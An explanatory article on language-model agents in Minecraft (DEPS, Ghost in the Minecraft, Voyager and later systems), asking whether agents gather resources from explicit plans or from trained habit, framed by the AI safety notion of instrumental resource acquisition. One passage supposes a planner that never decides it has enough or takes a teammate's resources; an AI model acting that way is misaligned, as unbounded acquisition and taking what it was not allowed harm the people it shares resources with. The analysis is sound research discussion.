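# Language-model agents in Minecraft and explicitly planned resource gathering

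## Gathering in Minecraft and two reasons an agent might do it

Minecraft is a sandbox video game from the Swedish company Mojang Studios. It had its full release in 2011 and has sold over 425 million copies, more than any other video game. Players move through a world of cube-shaped blocks (dirt, stone, wood, ore, lava), break them to collect materials, and use the materials to make tools and buildings. The game has no compulsory goal. Researchers have long used it to test agents, which are programs that observe the game and choose what to do. Since 2023, many of these agents have run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. They play by writing out which materials to gather, in what order and for what purpose.

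Other agents learned to gather the same materials because their training rewarded them for it. Both kinds chop wood and dig iron, so you can't tell from the gathering alone why an agent does it. A capable agent that acquires resources may have worked out that its goal needs them, or it may be repeating what was rewarded in training. Minecraft is a convenient place to investigate this because its recipes specify exactly how much of each material a given goal needs.

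### Survival play

In survival mode, a player starts with an empty inventory (a limited set of slots for carried items) in a world generated from a random seed. The player can collect logs from a tree with bare hands and turn them into planks, then turn the planks into sticks or a crafting table, the block on which a player makes tools. A furnace smelts ore into metal ingots and cooks food. Day and night pass in a 20-minute cycle, monsters appear in the dark, and attacks, falls, drowning and hunger reduce the player's health. A player who dies drops everything and reappears at the starting point, or at a bed if they have slept in one. The dropped items vanish after five minutes, and replacing them takes time, so even a player with modest goals benefits from keeping spares in a chest.

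The pickaxe is the most important tool for gathering. According to the player-written Minecraft Wiki, a pickaxe takes two sticks and three units of one material, and breaking an ore block with too weak a pickaxe yields nothing. Stone needs at least a wooden pickaxe, iron ore a stone one, and diamond ore an iron one. In this tech tree, each tier of tools (wood, stone, iron, diamond) gives access to the materials for the next. A player starting with bare hands needs three pickaxes to get a first diamond, which together take three planks, three cobblestones, three iron ingots and six sticks, plus a crafting table and a furnace. Tools also wear out. A wooden pickaxe lasts for 60 blocks and an iron one for 251, so the amount of iron needed depends on how much digging remains.

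Getting diamonds is an early step toward killing the Ender Dragon, which triggers the closing credits. To reach the dragon, a player mines obsidian, which requires a diamond pickaxe or better, and uses it to build a portal to the Nether, a second world of lava and fortresses. Creatures there called blazes drop rods. The player combines powder from the rods with pearls from tall creatures called Endermen to make Eyes of Ender. A thrown eye flies toward the nearest stronghold, an underground structure where twelve eyes open a portal to the End, the dragon's world. Ten crystals keep healing the dragon until someone destroys them. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) count thirteen dependent steps on this route, which four agents running Google DeepMind's model completed in a little over 27 hours.

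### The diamond as a standard test

In *MineRL*, which presents a dataset of recorded human play, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) explain why Minecraft suits research. The game has no single objective, so players set their own, and most of these objectives require a strict set of prerequisite items. Their diagram of these dependencies covers 371 items. Worlds are also generated randomly, so a route memorised in one is useless in the next. A memorised list of materials still works in every world, which makes it harder to tell whether an agent is reasoning or recalling.

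The standard task is ObtainDiamond, in which an agent starts with nothing and must get a diamond. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *The MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, set its terms for a public contest. The agent appears at a random location, and the attempt (an "episode") ends when it gets a diamond, dies, or has used 18,000 time steps, which is 15 minutes of play. They estimate that iron is 20 times as common as diamond and say that reaching a diamond by random exploration is practically impossible. Estimates of the human effort vary widely. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCU*, count over 20 subgoals (intermediate results, such as holding three iron ingots, that a later step needs) and say that the task often takes hours. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, say that proficient players take a median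 of more than 20 minutes to get diamond tools, which require more than one diamond. The two estimates presumably refer to different players.

The contest paid agents along the way. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, list these rewards, each available once per episode:

| Item | Reward | Use on the way to a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | Becomes planks |
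| Planks | 2 | Sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe |
| Stick | 4 | Handles for every tool |
| Crafting table | 4 | Tool recipes |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | Mines stone |
| Stone | 16 | Stone pickaxe, furnace |
| Furnace | 32 | Smelts iron ore |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | Mines iron ore |
| Iron ore | 64 | Becomes ingots |
| Iron ingot | 128 | Iron pickaxe |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | Mines diamond |
| Diamond | 1,024 | Ends the episode |

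An agent earns 1,571 points for a perfect episode and 547 for collecting every item except the diamond. The organisers made the rewards rise steeply because they wanted to credit agents that got further over agents that reliably collected the easy items. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes an entrant in the contest, points out that a second log earns nothing, yet an agent that stops at one log can't make all the tools it needs. Extra logs raise the score only through the items they later make possible.

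This was very hard for agents. No team obtained a diamond in 2019, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In 2021 the main track banned hand-written behaviour and limited training to eight million interactions with the game. Its winner averaged 76.97 points, while an agent that always reached the stone pickaxe and furnace but got no further would average 99. A second track allowed any method, and its best agent got a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes, after 2.5 billion frames of training with more elaborate rewards. The runner-up's designers wrote the whole sequence of steps by hand and used learning only for chopping trees. Their agent got an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and a diamond in 10%.

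So a person could write down the order of gathering and get most of the way to a diamond. As Kanervisto and colleagues note, crafting in that environment takes a single if-then statement once the agent has the materials. Much of the difficulty lay in seeing, moving, digging and searching. How much of that an agent has to do itself depends on the interface.

### Code or pixels

An agent can play Minecraft through code. PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer* is an open-source JavaScript library that lets a program read the state of the game (position, health, inventory, surrounding blocks) and order actions such as digging, crafting or attacking. According to its documentation, it takes "Milliseconds to find any block." A language model connected to Mineflayer never sees the screen. It might write a short program to walk to certain coordinates and mine every iron ore within 16 blocks, then read the text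 that comes back. An add-on plans the walking route. As Faldor and colleagues acknowledge, the text can include blocks behind solid rock, which no human player could see.

The other interface is the one people use, with an image of the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Baker and colleagues had their agents choose an action 20 times a second. An agent already facing a tree needs 60 attack actions in a row to get one log. They estimate the chance of a naive random player doing this at one half to the power of 60, which is less than one in a billion billion. A proficient human needs about 970 actions to make a crafting table, mostly for finding wood and dragging items around a menu, and about 24,000 to make diamond tools. The MineRL contest used an interface between the two. Its agents saw an image of 64 by 64 pixels, but they could also read their inventory directly and craft an item with one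 action.

Scores from code-based and pixel-based agents don't belong in one ranking. A code-based agent can sometimes find diamonds with a query, while a pixel-based agent has to dig tunnels and recognise a few pale blue specks in the dark. The units also differ. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) measured the progress of *VOYAGER*, an early language-model agent built on Mineflayer, in rounds of prompting. They declined to compare it with pixel-based agents because this would not be "an apple-to-apple comparison". Even agents with similar interfaces have rarely been tested on the same tasks, and Zheng and colleagues complain that each Minecraft agent comes with its own set.

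Differences between interfaces matter less for the question of why agents gather. They affect speed and success rates, which depend on perception and motor control as well as planning. But an observer can still compare agents across interfaces by which materials they sought, how many they took, and what they did with them, provided the observer takes into account what each agent could see. For example, an agent may dig straight through rock to a hidden ore because the block list gave the ore's location.

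### How the two kinds of agent come to act

A prompted language model plays in a loop. The software around it, called the harness, sends it a text with the goal and the current state of the game. The model replies with an action or a program, and the harness carries it out and includes the result or error message in the next text. In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 writes a program to craft a stone shovel, and the harness returns a message that two more planks are needed to make sticks. The next version of the program counts the sticks and planks in the inventory and, if there are too few, mines a log first. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and only the text it receives changes.

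Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves to produce a policy, a rule (usually a trained neural network) that turns observations into actions. The policy is written π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), the probability of taking action a at time t given everything the agent has observed up to then. During training, the agent plays many episodes and receives rewards, which are numerical scores for what it did. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make behaviour that led to a larger total reward more probable. This procedure doesn't require the network to represent what a log is for. The network might learn to do so if that helps it earn reward, but training will just as readily strengthen a network that only connects "tree ahead" with "keep hitting", provided that hitting earns reward. After training, the agent follows the policy without receiving rewards.

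Knowing whether an agent is a language model or a reinforcement learner isn't enough to tell whether it gathers from a plan or out of habit. A prompted language model is also a policy in the sense just given, and developers now train their models with reinforcement learning after the original training on text. A system that writes fluent plans could still gather out of habit, and a policy trained on reward could have learned to work out what it needs.

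### One tree, two reasons

An instrumental goal is a goal an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, rather than for its own sake. A well-known claim in AI safety is that the same resources are useful for very different final goals, so agents with little else in common would all be inclined to acquire them. Outside the game, the usual examples are money and computing power.

Minecraft offers a small, checkable case of different goals requiring the same resources. Every tool requires wood. Guss and colleagues charted the order in which human players obtained items while pursuing a diamond, an iron pickaxe or cooked meat. Players seeking a diamond collected wood, torches and iron ore along the way. Those seeking only an iron pickaxe needed all of these too, and those seeking cooked meat needed some of them, so the overlap shrinks as the goals become less alike. This overlap shows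 only that the resources are useful, not how much of them an agent will take. For a fixed goal, that amount can be calculated from the recipes.

Two agents can fell the same tree for different reasons and be indistinguishable on video. The first must get a diamond and has no crafting table. It has worked out that it needs planks to make a table and logs to make planks. The second learned in Treechop, another MineRL task, which starts the agent in a forest with an iron axe and gives it one point per unit of wood until it has 64.

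The first agent's felling is *planned acquisition*, meaning it gathers a resource because it has worked out that its current goal requires it. The second agent's is *habitual acquisition*, meaning it gathers a resource because training rewarded doing so, whether or not the current goal requires it.

The two accounts lead to different predictions if each agent starts next to a crafting table and a full chest of planks. The table-maker should walk past the trees and look for stone, while the Treechop agent should go on chopping, even if its new task is to fetch a bucket of water. To predict what the table-maker will do, an observer needs to know its goal, its stock and what it believes about the recipes. For the Treechop agent, it is useful to know what it was rewarded for and in what surroundings.

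In practice, planning and habit will be harder to tell apart. A sensible planner keeps spare logs because tools break and death empties the inventory, so a surplus doesn't prove habit. A habit may also stop at a sensible point, such as 64 logs, simply because training episodes ended there. The standard task, ObtainDiamond, is nearly useless for distinguishing them because it rewards items in the order of the tech tree. An agent with only habits learned from that task would gather wood, stone and iron in the same order as a planner. Separating planning from habit requires situations where what the agent needs differs from what it was rewarded for in the past. It also requires considering a third possibility, that a language model is reciting a guide it has read.

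Planned gathering is not necessarily more restrained than habitual gathering. A planner that needs one diamond has a stopping point, but it may never conclude that it has enough if its goal is to "discover as many different things as possible", or is so uncertain that more supplies always improve the odds a little. It can also find ways of getting resources that were never rewarded, such as emptying a teammate's chest. A habit usually stays closer to the situations that trained it, which makes it wasteful when the goal changes but somewhat easier to predict for anyone who knows the training.

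## Working out what to gather: DEPS and Ghost in the Minecraft

An agent can plan its gathering by starting from the item it wants and working backwards. It identifies the ingredients and tool the item requires, does the same for each of those, and stops when it reaches something it can collect with bare hands. Two systems from 2023, DEPS and Ghost in the Minecraft (GITM), had language models do this in writing. Their published logs and prompts show how much of this planning the model did and how much its designers had already done.

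### From a diamond pickaxe back to three logs

Suppose a player with an empty inventory wants a diamond pickaxe. The tech tree requires making all four pickaxes in turn. Each takes two sticks and three units of its material, so the player needs eight sticks in total. One log makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks. A crafting table takes four planks, and a furnace takes eight cobblestone, which comes from mining stone. The table below lists the sticks in their own row.

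| To make | Planks | Cobblestone | Iron ore | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4 | | | |
| Eight sticks | 4 | | | |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 | | | |
| Stone pickaxe | | 3 | | |
| Furnace | | 8 | | |
| Iron pickaxe | | | 3 | |
| Diamond pickaxe | | | | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

Three logs give twelve planks, so one is left over. The same rule works at every step. Suppose an agent needs n of some item and already holds h, and the recipe turns m units of an ingredient into b units of the item. The agent then needs

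m × ⌈(n − h) / b⌉

units of the ingredient, where the brackets mean rounding up, and none at all if h is already as large as n. For the planks, this is 1 × ⌈11 / 4⌉ = 3 logs. A player who starts with eleven planks in a chest needs no logs.

A player who wants only one diamond makes three pickaxes, which take six sticks. Sticks are crafted four at a time, so the player has to make eight, and the total is still eleven planks. The two leftover sticks are enough for a diamond pickaxe, so making one takes only two more diamonds.

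The furnace also needs fuel for three smelts. Three logs are still enough if the player burns coal. In a DEPS log discussed below, the agent's stock of planks fell by two over three smelts. Burning planks at that rate brings the total to thirteen planks, so the player has to cut a fourth log and has three planks left over.

A plan like this sets when to stop gathering. Once the player has four logs, eleven cobblestone, three iron ores and three diamonds, a fifth log helps with the goal only as a spare. An observer can learn more from the amounts gathered than from the order, since habits from ObtainDiamond would produce the same order. The amount of stone is a poor guide, though, because anyone who digs a tunnel collects a lot of it.

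### How DEPS repairs a failed plan

In *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) tried to fix a weakness of earlier language-model planners. (This Wang is not the one who led the work on VOYAGER.) Those planners either wrote one plan at the start and kept to it, or received feedback only on whether each step had worked. Getting a diamond takes at least 13 subgoals in the right order, so one mistake in the plan could make the whole attempt fail.

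In DEPS, a language model writes the plan as a short program. Each line gives an item to mine or craft, the quantity, and the materials and tool needed. A separate neural network, the controller, carries out each line by choosing basic actions based on the screen image and a little extra data, such as the agent's position. It learned to do this by imitating recorded play.

The paper prints one complete attempt at a diamond. The first plan came from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. It said to mine three logs, make planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine two cobblestone, craft a stone pickaxe from three cobblestone, and mine the diamond with that. The plan was one cobblestone short, and it left out iron altogether. DEPS dealt with the cobblestone as follows:

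1. **Describe.** When crafting the stone pickaxe failed, a component called the descriptor turned the game's data into text. It listed the steps that had worked, the step that had failed, and the inventory, which included seven planks, two sticks and two cobblestone.
2. **Explain.** The language model wrote down why the step had failed: the recipe takes three cobblestone and the agent had two.
3. **Plan.** DEPS added the description and the explanation to the prompt, and the model wrote a new plan starting from the current inventory. It now said to mine one more cobblestone, craft the stone pickaxe and mine the diamond.
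4. **Select.** A second trained network chose which line to pursue first wherever the plan left the order or the source open. Here there was nothing to choose, because each line depended on the one before.

The new plan still didn't include iron, so the agent failed again at the diamond. The model explained that mining diamond requires an iron pickaxe and added iron to the plan. The next five plans also failed. The agent first had no furnace, then too little cobblestone to make one. The next plan's furnace step left out the crafting table. After that, the agent had only one of the three iron ingots the pickaxe requires, and finally it had no sticks. It got the diamond with the eighth plan.

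The selector matters when several subgoals are possible at once, for example when the agent needs both coal and iron ore, or could take wood from any of three kinds of tree. For each candidate goal g in the current situation s, the network predicts μ(g, s), the number of time steps the agent would take to achieve it. It learned to do this from recordings that show when each goal was reached. DEPS then picks a goal with probability

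P(g) = exp(−μ(g, s)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′, s)),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. If two goals were 2 and 3 steps away, it would pick the nearer one 73% of the time, and with a gap of ten steps it would pick the nearer one almost always. In a savanna, where only acacia trees grow, the agent chops acacia and doesn't go looking for oak. The selector changes where the agent gets its wood and what it fetches first, but the amounts still come from the plan.

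Some repairs in the diamond log are clear cases of planned acquisition. When the agent had one ingot and needed three, the model's plan was to get two more ores, which matches the rule above. Elsewhere the reasoning is sloppier. When the agent had six cobblestone and needed eight, the plan was to mine eight more instead of two. The model's output also had one plank making two sticks, although the game only makes sticks four at a time from two planks. The agent had five planks, so this error had no effect.

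The first plan looks partly copied from a worked example in the prompt. That example, for a stone sword, also begins with three logs, twelve planks and four sticks, then mines two cobblestone, which is enough for a sword but one too few for a pickaxe. The model probably adapted the nearest example at first and only began to work out what this goal required once the plan went wrong.

The final inventory also held 20 dirt and 64 stone that were not in any plan. The agent presumably picked them up while digging towards the ore. Someone who looked only at the final inventory might wrongly conclude that the agent had been hoarding.

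### What DEPS achieved

Wang and colleagues tested DEPS on 71 tasks, ranging from making planks and wooden doors to making iron tools and, hardest of all, obtaining a diamond. The agent started each run at a random place and had between 3,000 and 12,000 steps, or up to ten minutes of play. They compared DEPS with five earlier language-model planning methods, all using the same controller. The best of these was Code as Policies, in which the model writes code that checks the inventory as it runs. With both methods using Codex, DEPS succeeded 48.6% of the time on average, compared with 25.8% for Code as Policies.

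Repair accounted for most of DEPS's success. When the agent could follow only its first plan, it succeeded in 28.6% of runs on the basic tasks and 0.6% on a group of tasks that required iron. With as many repairs as the prompt had room for, these figures rose to 79.8% and 12.6%. Each repair makes the prompt longer, and Codex could fit about seven or eight rounds. With five rounds, the agent never obtained the diamond, which is consistent with the log above, where it needed seven.

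The selector helped most when time was short. Without it, the success rate on the iron tasks fell from 12.6% to 4.6%. In a separate test, the agent had two, three or four goals that it could pursue in any order. Choosing the order with the selector beat a fixed order by 22 to 33 percentage points, and the gap grew with the number of goals.

A better language model also helped, though less than repair did. GPT-4's first plans succeeded in 49.2% of runs on the basic tasks, and repair raised this to 89.3%. On the iron tasks, success rates after repair ranged from 5.2% with ChatGPT to 16.4% with GPT-4, so the paper's description of the repaired rates as almost identical across language models doesn't fit those tasks well.

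DEPS got a diamond in 0.59% of runs, while the five other planners never got one. The paper reports at least 30 runs per task, but there were presumably far more for this one, since 30 runs can't produce a rate of 0.59%. The controller was the main obstacle. It got one oak log in 39% of tries, three iron ores in 16%, and, with the right pickaxe, a diamond in 35%. An agent with one try at each would succeed at all three about 2% of the time.

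To test the plans on their own, the researchers replaced the controller with an idealised one, which they call an oracle, and the success rate rose to 60%. It was 50% in a text-only version of the game that keeps just the recipes and mining rules. Wang and colleagues conclude that the controller was the bottleneck. It was clearly the larger problem, but the planner still failed 40% to 50% of the time when the task didn't involve vision or movement.

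### GITM and its tree of subgoals

*Ghost in the Minecraft* (GITM; Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tackled both problems by giving the planner the recipes and replacing the learned controller with hand-written scripts. GITM writes every goal with the same five fields: object, count, materials, tool and useful information. To fill them in, it retrieves text from the Minecraft Wiki and the game's recipes and passes it to GPT-3.5, with a prompt to rely on this text and not purely on the model's own knowledge.

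Each material and tool then becomes a subgoal with five fields of its own, and the process repeats until it reaches subgoals with no prerequisites. For an iron pickaxe, the first branches are three iron ingots, two sticks and a crafting table. The ingots require iron ore and a furnace, and the ore requires a stone pickaxe. GITM works through this tree from the bottom up, so the agent completes a subgoal's prerequisites before starting the subgoal.

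Following such a tree literally overcounts the materials needed, because a crafting table appears under every pickaxe and each branch rounds its own sticks up to four. GITM's planner also receives the current inventory, so it has a chance to skip what the agent already has.

For each subgoal, GPT-3.5 writes a list of *structured actions*, named commands such as "explore", "approach", "mine", "dig down" and "craft". To choose these commands, the researchers had a language model break down 3,141 tasks from MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. They kept the common actions and merged similar ones. To get iron ore, the model can order the agent to dig down to a certain level, explore until ore is visible, approach it and mine it. When an action fails, the model receives the reason and revises the list from that point. The diamond tests allowed up to 30 queries per subgoal.

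GITM also stores action lists that worked. After five successes at a subgoal, the model merges the lists into one general plan, leaving out steps that were irrelevant or worked by luck. This is the part of GITM closest to habit, since the agent repeats what succeeded before. But GITM only retrieves a stored plan for a subgoal in the current tree, so the memory only affects how the agent gets an item such as iron once the tree has called for it.

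GITM succeeded in 67.5% of 40 games of ObtainDiamond, each limited to ten minutes. Zhu and colleagues also ran 40 games with each of several reduced versions of the agent. The table gives the percentage of games in which the agent got each item as the researchers added its parts one by one.

| Version | Crafting table | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
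| Planner and scripts only | 57.5 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus subgoal tree | 90.0 | 90.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Plus feedback on actions | 97.5 | 95.0 | 77.5 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| Plus wiki text and recipes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Plus memory of past plans | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 67.5 |

All five versions had the scripts, so good motor control alone isn't enough to get a diamond. The supplied text raised the number of games with a diamond from 2 in 40 to 14 in 40. That text includes both the recipes and the depths at which diamonds are common, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

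Zhu and colleagues also tested GITM on 262 different items, and it obtained every one at least once. The testing was generous, with no time limit and up to 200 games for any item that GITM obtained no more than once in 20. It obtained rabbit stew once in 200 games. The list also excluded items available only by trading with villagers, opening treasure chests or finding special structures. Even so, the range is impressive. GITM made a diamond pickaxe in half its games, and switching from one item to another required only a different goal in the prompt.

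### The comparison with reward-trained agents

The GITM paper presents its diamond result as an improvement over reinforcement learning. GITM obtained a diamond in 67.5% of games, compared with 20% for VPT, which learned from videos of human play and then from reward, and 0.01% for DreamerV3, which learned from reward alone. GITM also had less time per game than either. Zhu and colleagues credit the result to the language model's long-term planning and the text knowledge.

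That explanation omits the interface, which helped GITM a great deal. VPT had to dig and craft with a mouse and keyboard, as people do. GITM's designers set the breaking speed to 100, mainly following DreamerV3's setup, so VPT is at a disadvantage here. GITM also crafted items by calling a function. It found its way with a standard path-planning algorithm, and its digging script cut a tunnel one block wide and two high until ore came into view. It sensed its surroundings with simulated laser rays, spaced five degrees apart, and didn't use the screen image.

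DEPS gives a rough idea of how much GITM's scripts helped. It got a diamond in 0.59% of runs with its learned controller and in 60% with the oracle controller, close to GITM's 67.5%. The tests differed in other ways, but most of GITM's lead over DEPS probably came from the scripts. GITM's paper counts DEPS among the systems held back by a reward-trained controller, but the DEPS controller learned by imitation.

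The figures for DreamerV3 are also unreliable. The GITM paper reports that it obtained a diamond in 0.01% of games, while the DEPS paper reports 2%, a 200-fold difference.

The comparison of training compute has a similar problem. GITM needed two days on a single 32-core machine, compared with 6,480 GPU-days for VPT and 17 for DreamerV3. GITM's two days don't include the compute used to train GPT-3.5 or the work of the people who wrote the scripts and the wiki. GITM could also read the recipes that a reward-trained agent has to discover by playing.

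*MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that giving agents privileged access to hidden game state makes them look more competent than they are. Its benchmark bans administrator commands, map-wide lookups and scans beyond the area the game has loaded. Working with eight experienced players under these rules, GPT-4o failed 71 of 216 subtasks. The criticism only partly applies to GITM, whose designers say they took care not to let it see through solid blocks. GITM's advantage came instead from faster digging, ready-made skills and supplied recipes.

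One of GITM's claims still holds. VPT and DreamerV3 have their target built into their weights, so they would need more training to pursue a cake or a compass, while GITM can pursue either as soon as the goal changes. One would expect this flexibility from an agent that plans what to gather, and it doesn't depend on how fast the agent digs.

### How much of the planning is the model's

In DEPS, the model supplied most of the content of the plans. It had no recipe book, so the ingredients and quantities came from its training and a few examples. It also worked out why each failure happened. The designers supplied the format, the list of possible subgoals, and the component that reported what had gone wrong. Their examples also included some of the tech tree, such as that mining cobblestone requires a wooden pickaxe and mining iron ore requires a stone one. The examples shown for DEPS don't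 include the fact that mining diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so the model presumably learned that in training.

Knowledge of the game mattered more than the size of the model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Minecraft text from the internet. DEPS made a wooden pickaxe in 80% of runs with this model, compared with 50% with an untuned version more than five times as large. Much of what looks like reasoning about a goal's requirements may therefore be recalling recipes and doing some arithmetic.

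In GITM, the designers built more of the planning into their program, which reasons backward from the goal by calling the model once for each item and building a tree from the answers. At this stage, the model only reads a recipe and copies it into the right fields, so an ordinary program with a recipe table could produce the same tree. GPT-3.5 contributes more at the next level down, where it decides how to get an item with the available commands and what to try after a failure. When it had to plan the whole task without the tree, it never got as far as an iron pickaxe.

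Both systems gather things because the current goal requires them, so both count as planned acquisition. The written plan drives their behaviour because the software carries it out line by line, whereas models that act more freely might not follow their plans. In both systems, though, the planner is a language model with a good deal of scaffolding. The results show that this combination gathers according to need, but they are weaker evidence that a language model would do so without the scaffolding.

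### Diamonds from scratch in 2026

More recent models need less of this help. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three frontier models on the Mine Diamond from Scratch task, with the same 12,000-step limit as DEPS and GITM. The agents saw the screen and some text about their position and inventory. They acted through basic moves, such as attacking, walking and turning the camera, and through short routines, some of which they wrote themselves. The score was the number of milestones reached out of ten, averaged over three worlds.

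| Model | No lasting memory | With the new memory system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 6.3 | 10.0 |

The memory system stores past screenshots, places, notes and plans as files that the agent can search. With it, GPT-6-Astra completed the task in all three worlds. Two rival memory systems also did well, and the same model averaged 9.7 with the better one. Getting the diamond is therefore close to solved for the strongest models with a good memory, though three worlds is a small sample. The agents also had some guidance, since the log showed them when they had reached a milestone.

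The difficulty seems to have shifted from knowing what to gather to finding it. In another experiment, Su and colleagues asked new agents to mine iron, diamond or gold in a world that an earlier agent had explored. The new agents succeeded in 1 of 12 trials without the earlier agent's memory and in 11 of 12 with all of it. Memory from before the earlier agent had found the ore did not help. The agents that did well knew where the ore was and dug straight to it.

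Other researchers now train language models on reward in the game. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained three small models, called Logger, Miner and Smith, to make an iron pickaxe starting from nothing. At each turn the models bid for the right to act, and the winner writes an instruction for a separate controller. In 32 worlds they hadn't seen, the three models earned an average reward of 41.5, compared with 20.3 for a single model trained on reward.

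Before the reward training, the Logger was still taking about 80% of the turns at the 120th decision. Afterwards, its share at that point was about 45%, and the Miner's had risen from about 10% to 40%. The training had made the group more likely to move on from wood to stone and iron. These agents are both language-model planners and reward-trained agents, which the GITM paper treats as rival approaches. Their shift towards mining could reflect a better grasp of what the pickaxe requires, or just a habit of switching to mining at a better time.

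## Skill libraries and memories: Voyager and JARVIS-1

DEPS works out how to make a wooden pickaxe each time it needs one. GITM avoids some of that repetition by keeping action lists that worked. Voyager and JARVIS-1, also from 2023, go further by storing programs and plans, respectively, and looking them up for similar tasks. This saves their language models a lot of work, but it also makes planning harder to distinguish from repetition, because an agent that repeats what worked last time may not be checking whether it still needs the result.

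### Voyager's writing loop

Voyager runs on GPT-4 and acts through Mineflayer. Its automatic curriculum proposes each task, such as mining three logs. A loop then writes a program for the task, and a skill library stores the program if it works.

Wang and colleagues supplied the basic commands. One, mineBlock, takes a block's name and a number, and collects that many from within 32 blocks of the agent. Others craft an item, smelt ore, kill an animal or monster, or explore in one direction until something comes into view. GPT-4 combines these commands into longer programs. Its prompt contains the task, the agent's inventory and surroundings, and general advice on the task from GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. GPT-4 has to explain what went wrong in the previous attempt, if there was one, then list the steps and write the code.

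The harness runs the program and collects feedback. The commands print messages about the game, for example that the agent can't make an iron chestplate because it needs seven more iron ingots. The JavaScript interpreter reports errors in the code. GPT-4 once tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft. The error message named the nonexistent item, and GPT-4 rewrote the program to make a wooden axe from acacia planks. GPT-4 also tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, although cobblestone doesn't burn.

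A program can run without errors and still not do the task, so a second instance of GPT-4 acts as a critic. It receives the task and the agent's state after the program has run, and replies with its reasoning, a verdict and, after a failure, some advice. In one example from its prompt, the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, and the agent ends up with a crafting table, six planks and four sticks. The sample answer is that the agent has the materials but hasn't made the pickaxe, and should craft it from three planks and two sticks. The critic's advice goes into the next round with the other feedback. If four programs in a row fail, Voyager records the task as failed and gets another from the curriculum, but it can retry the failed task later.

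The critic relies mostly on the inventory. For example, it takes rotten flesh as proof that the agent has killed a zombie. It sometimes makes mistakes, such as not accepting string as proof of a dead spider. Its instructions also count exceeding the task's requirements as success, so an agent told to mine three logs passes with four.

### From program to skill

Wang and colleagues don't print the complete history of any one skill, but their examples of different skills cover each stage. In one example, GPT-4 repaired a stone shovel program when the agent ran short of planks. Once the critic accepts that the agent has made the shovel, Voyager adds the program to its library. GPT-3.5 describes the program in at most six sentences, and another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Voyager stores the program under this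 embedding.

When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving it. Voyager combines the suggestion with the latest feedback from the game, turns the result into an embedding too, and retrieves the five programs whose descriptions are closest. In a test with 309 samples, the relevant program was in the top five in 96.5% of cases and ranked first in 80.2%. Voyager then adds the five programs to GPT-4's prompt, with an instruction to reuse existing programs as much as possible.

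The researchers' example program for mining cobblestone shows how one program can reuse another. It checks the inventory for a wooden pickaxe and, if there isn't one, calls craftWoodenPickaxe, a separate program for making one. It then explores until it finds stone and mines eight blocks. The call takes a single line, and GPT-4 doesn't have to work out the steps for making the pickaxe again. Other stored programs call skills for crafting a furnace or a fishing rod in the same way.

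### How much the library helps

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three prompting methods that they adapted from text tasks. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion also has the agent criticize its own mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a goal into subgoals and works through them. Each method had three runs of up to 160 prompting rounds, and in each round the agent wrote and ran one program. The table gives the average number of rounds each method needed to reach each tier of tools.

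| Method | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 | 94 ± 72 | 135 ± 103 | Never |
| Voyager without library | 7 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 | 29 ± 11 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 21 ± 7 | 102 (1 run of 3) |

The best-known claim from this experiment is that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than earlier methods. The figure is AutoGPT's 92 rounds divided by Voyager's 6. Each method had three runs, and AutoGPT's results varied widely. The comparison also measures speed in rounds, not game time, and one program can take much longer to run than another. The other methods had only a general instruction to explore and get as many items as possible, while Voyager's curriculum gave it one manageable task at a time.

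The library contributed little to this lead. Without it, Voyager needed seven rounds for wooden tools, which is still 13 times faster than AutoGPT. The library should matter more further up the tech tree, where there are more steps to reuse, and Voyager did reach iron tools sooner with it, in 21 rounds rather than 29. The evidence at the diamond tier is a single run, since Voyager reached that tier in one of three attempts with the library and in none without it.

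A separate test gives better evidence. The researchers put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it one of four tasks it hadn't attempted before. GPT-4 broke each task down into subgoals, much as in DEPS, and the agent had up to 50 rounds. The table below gives the average number of rounds for each task. The agent succeeded in all three attempts unless the table shows fewer successes.

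| Method | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | Never | 30 (2 of 3) |
| Voyager without library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 | 27 | 26 |
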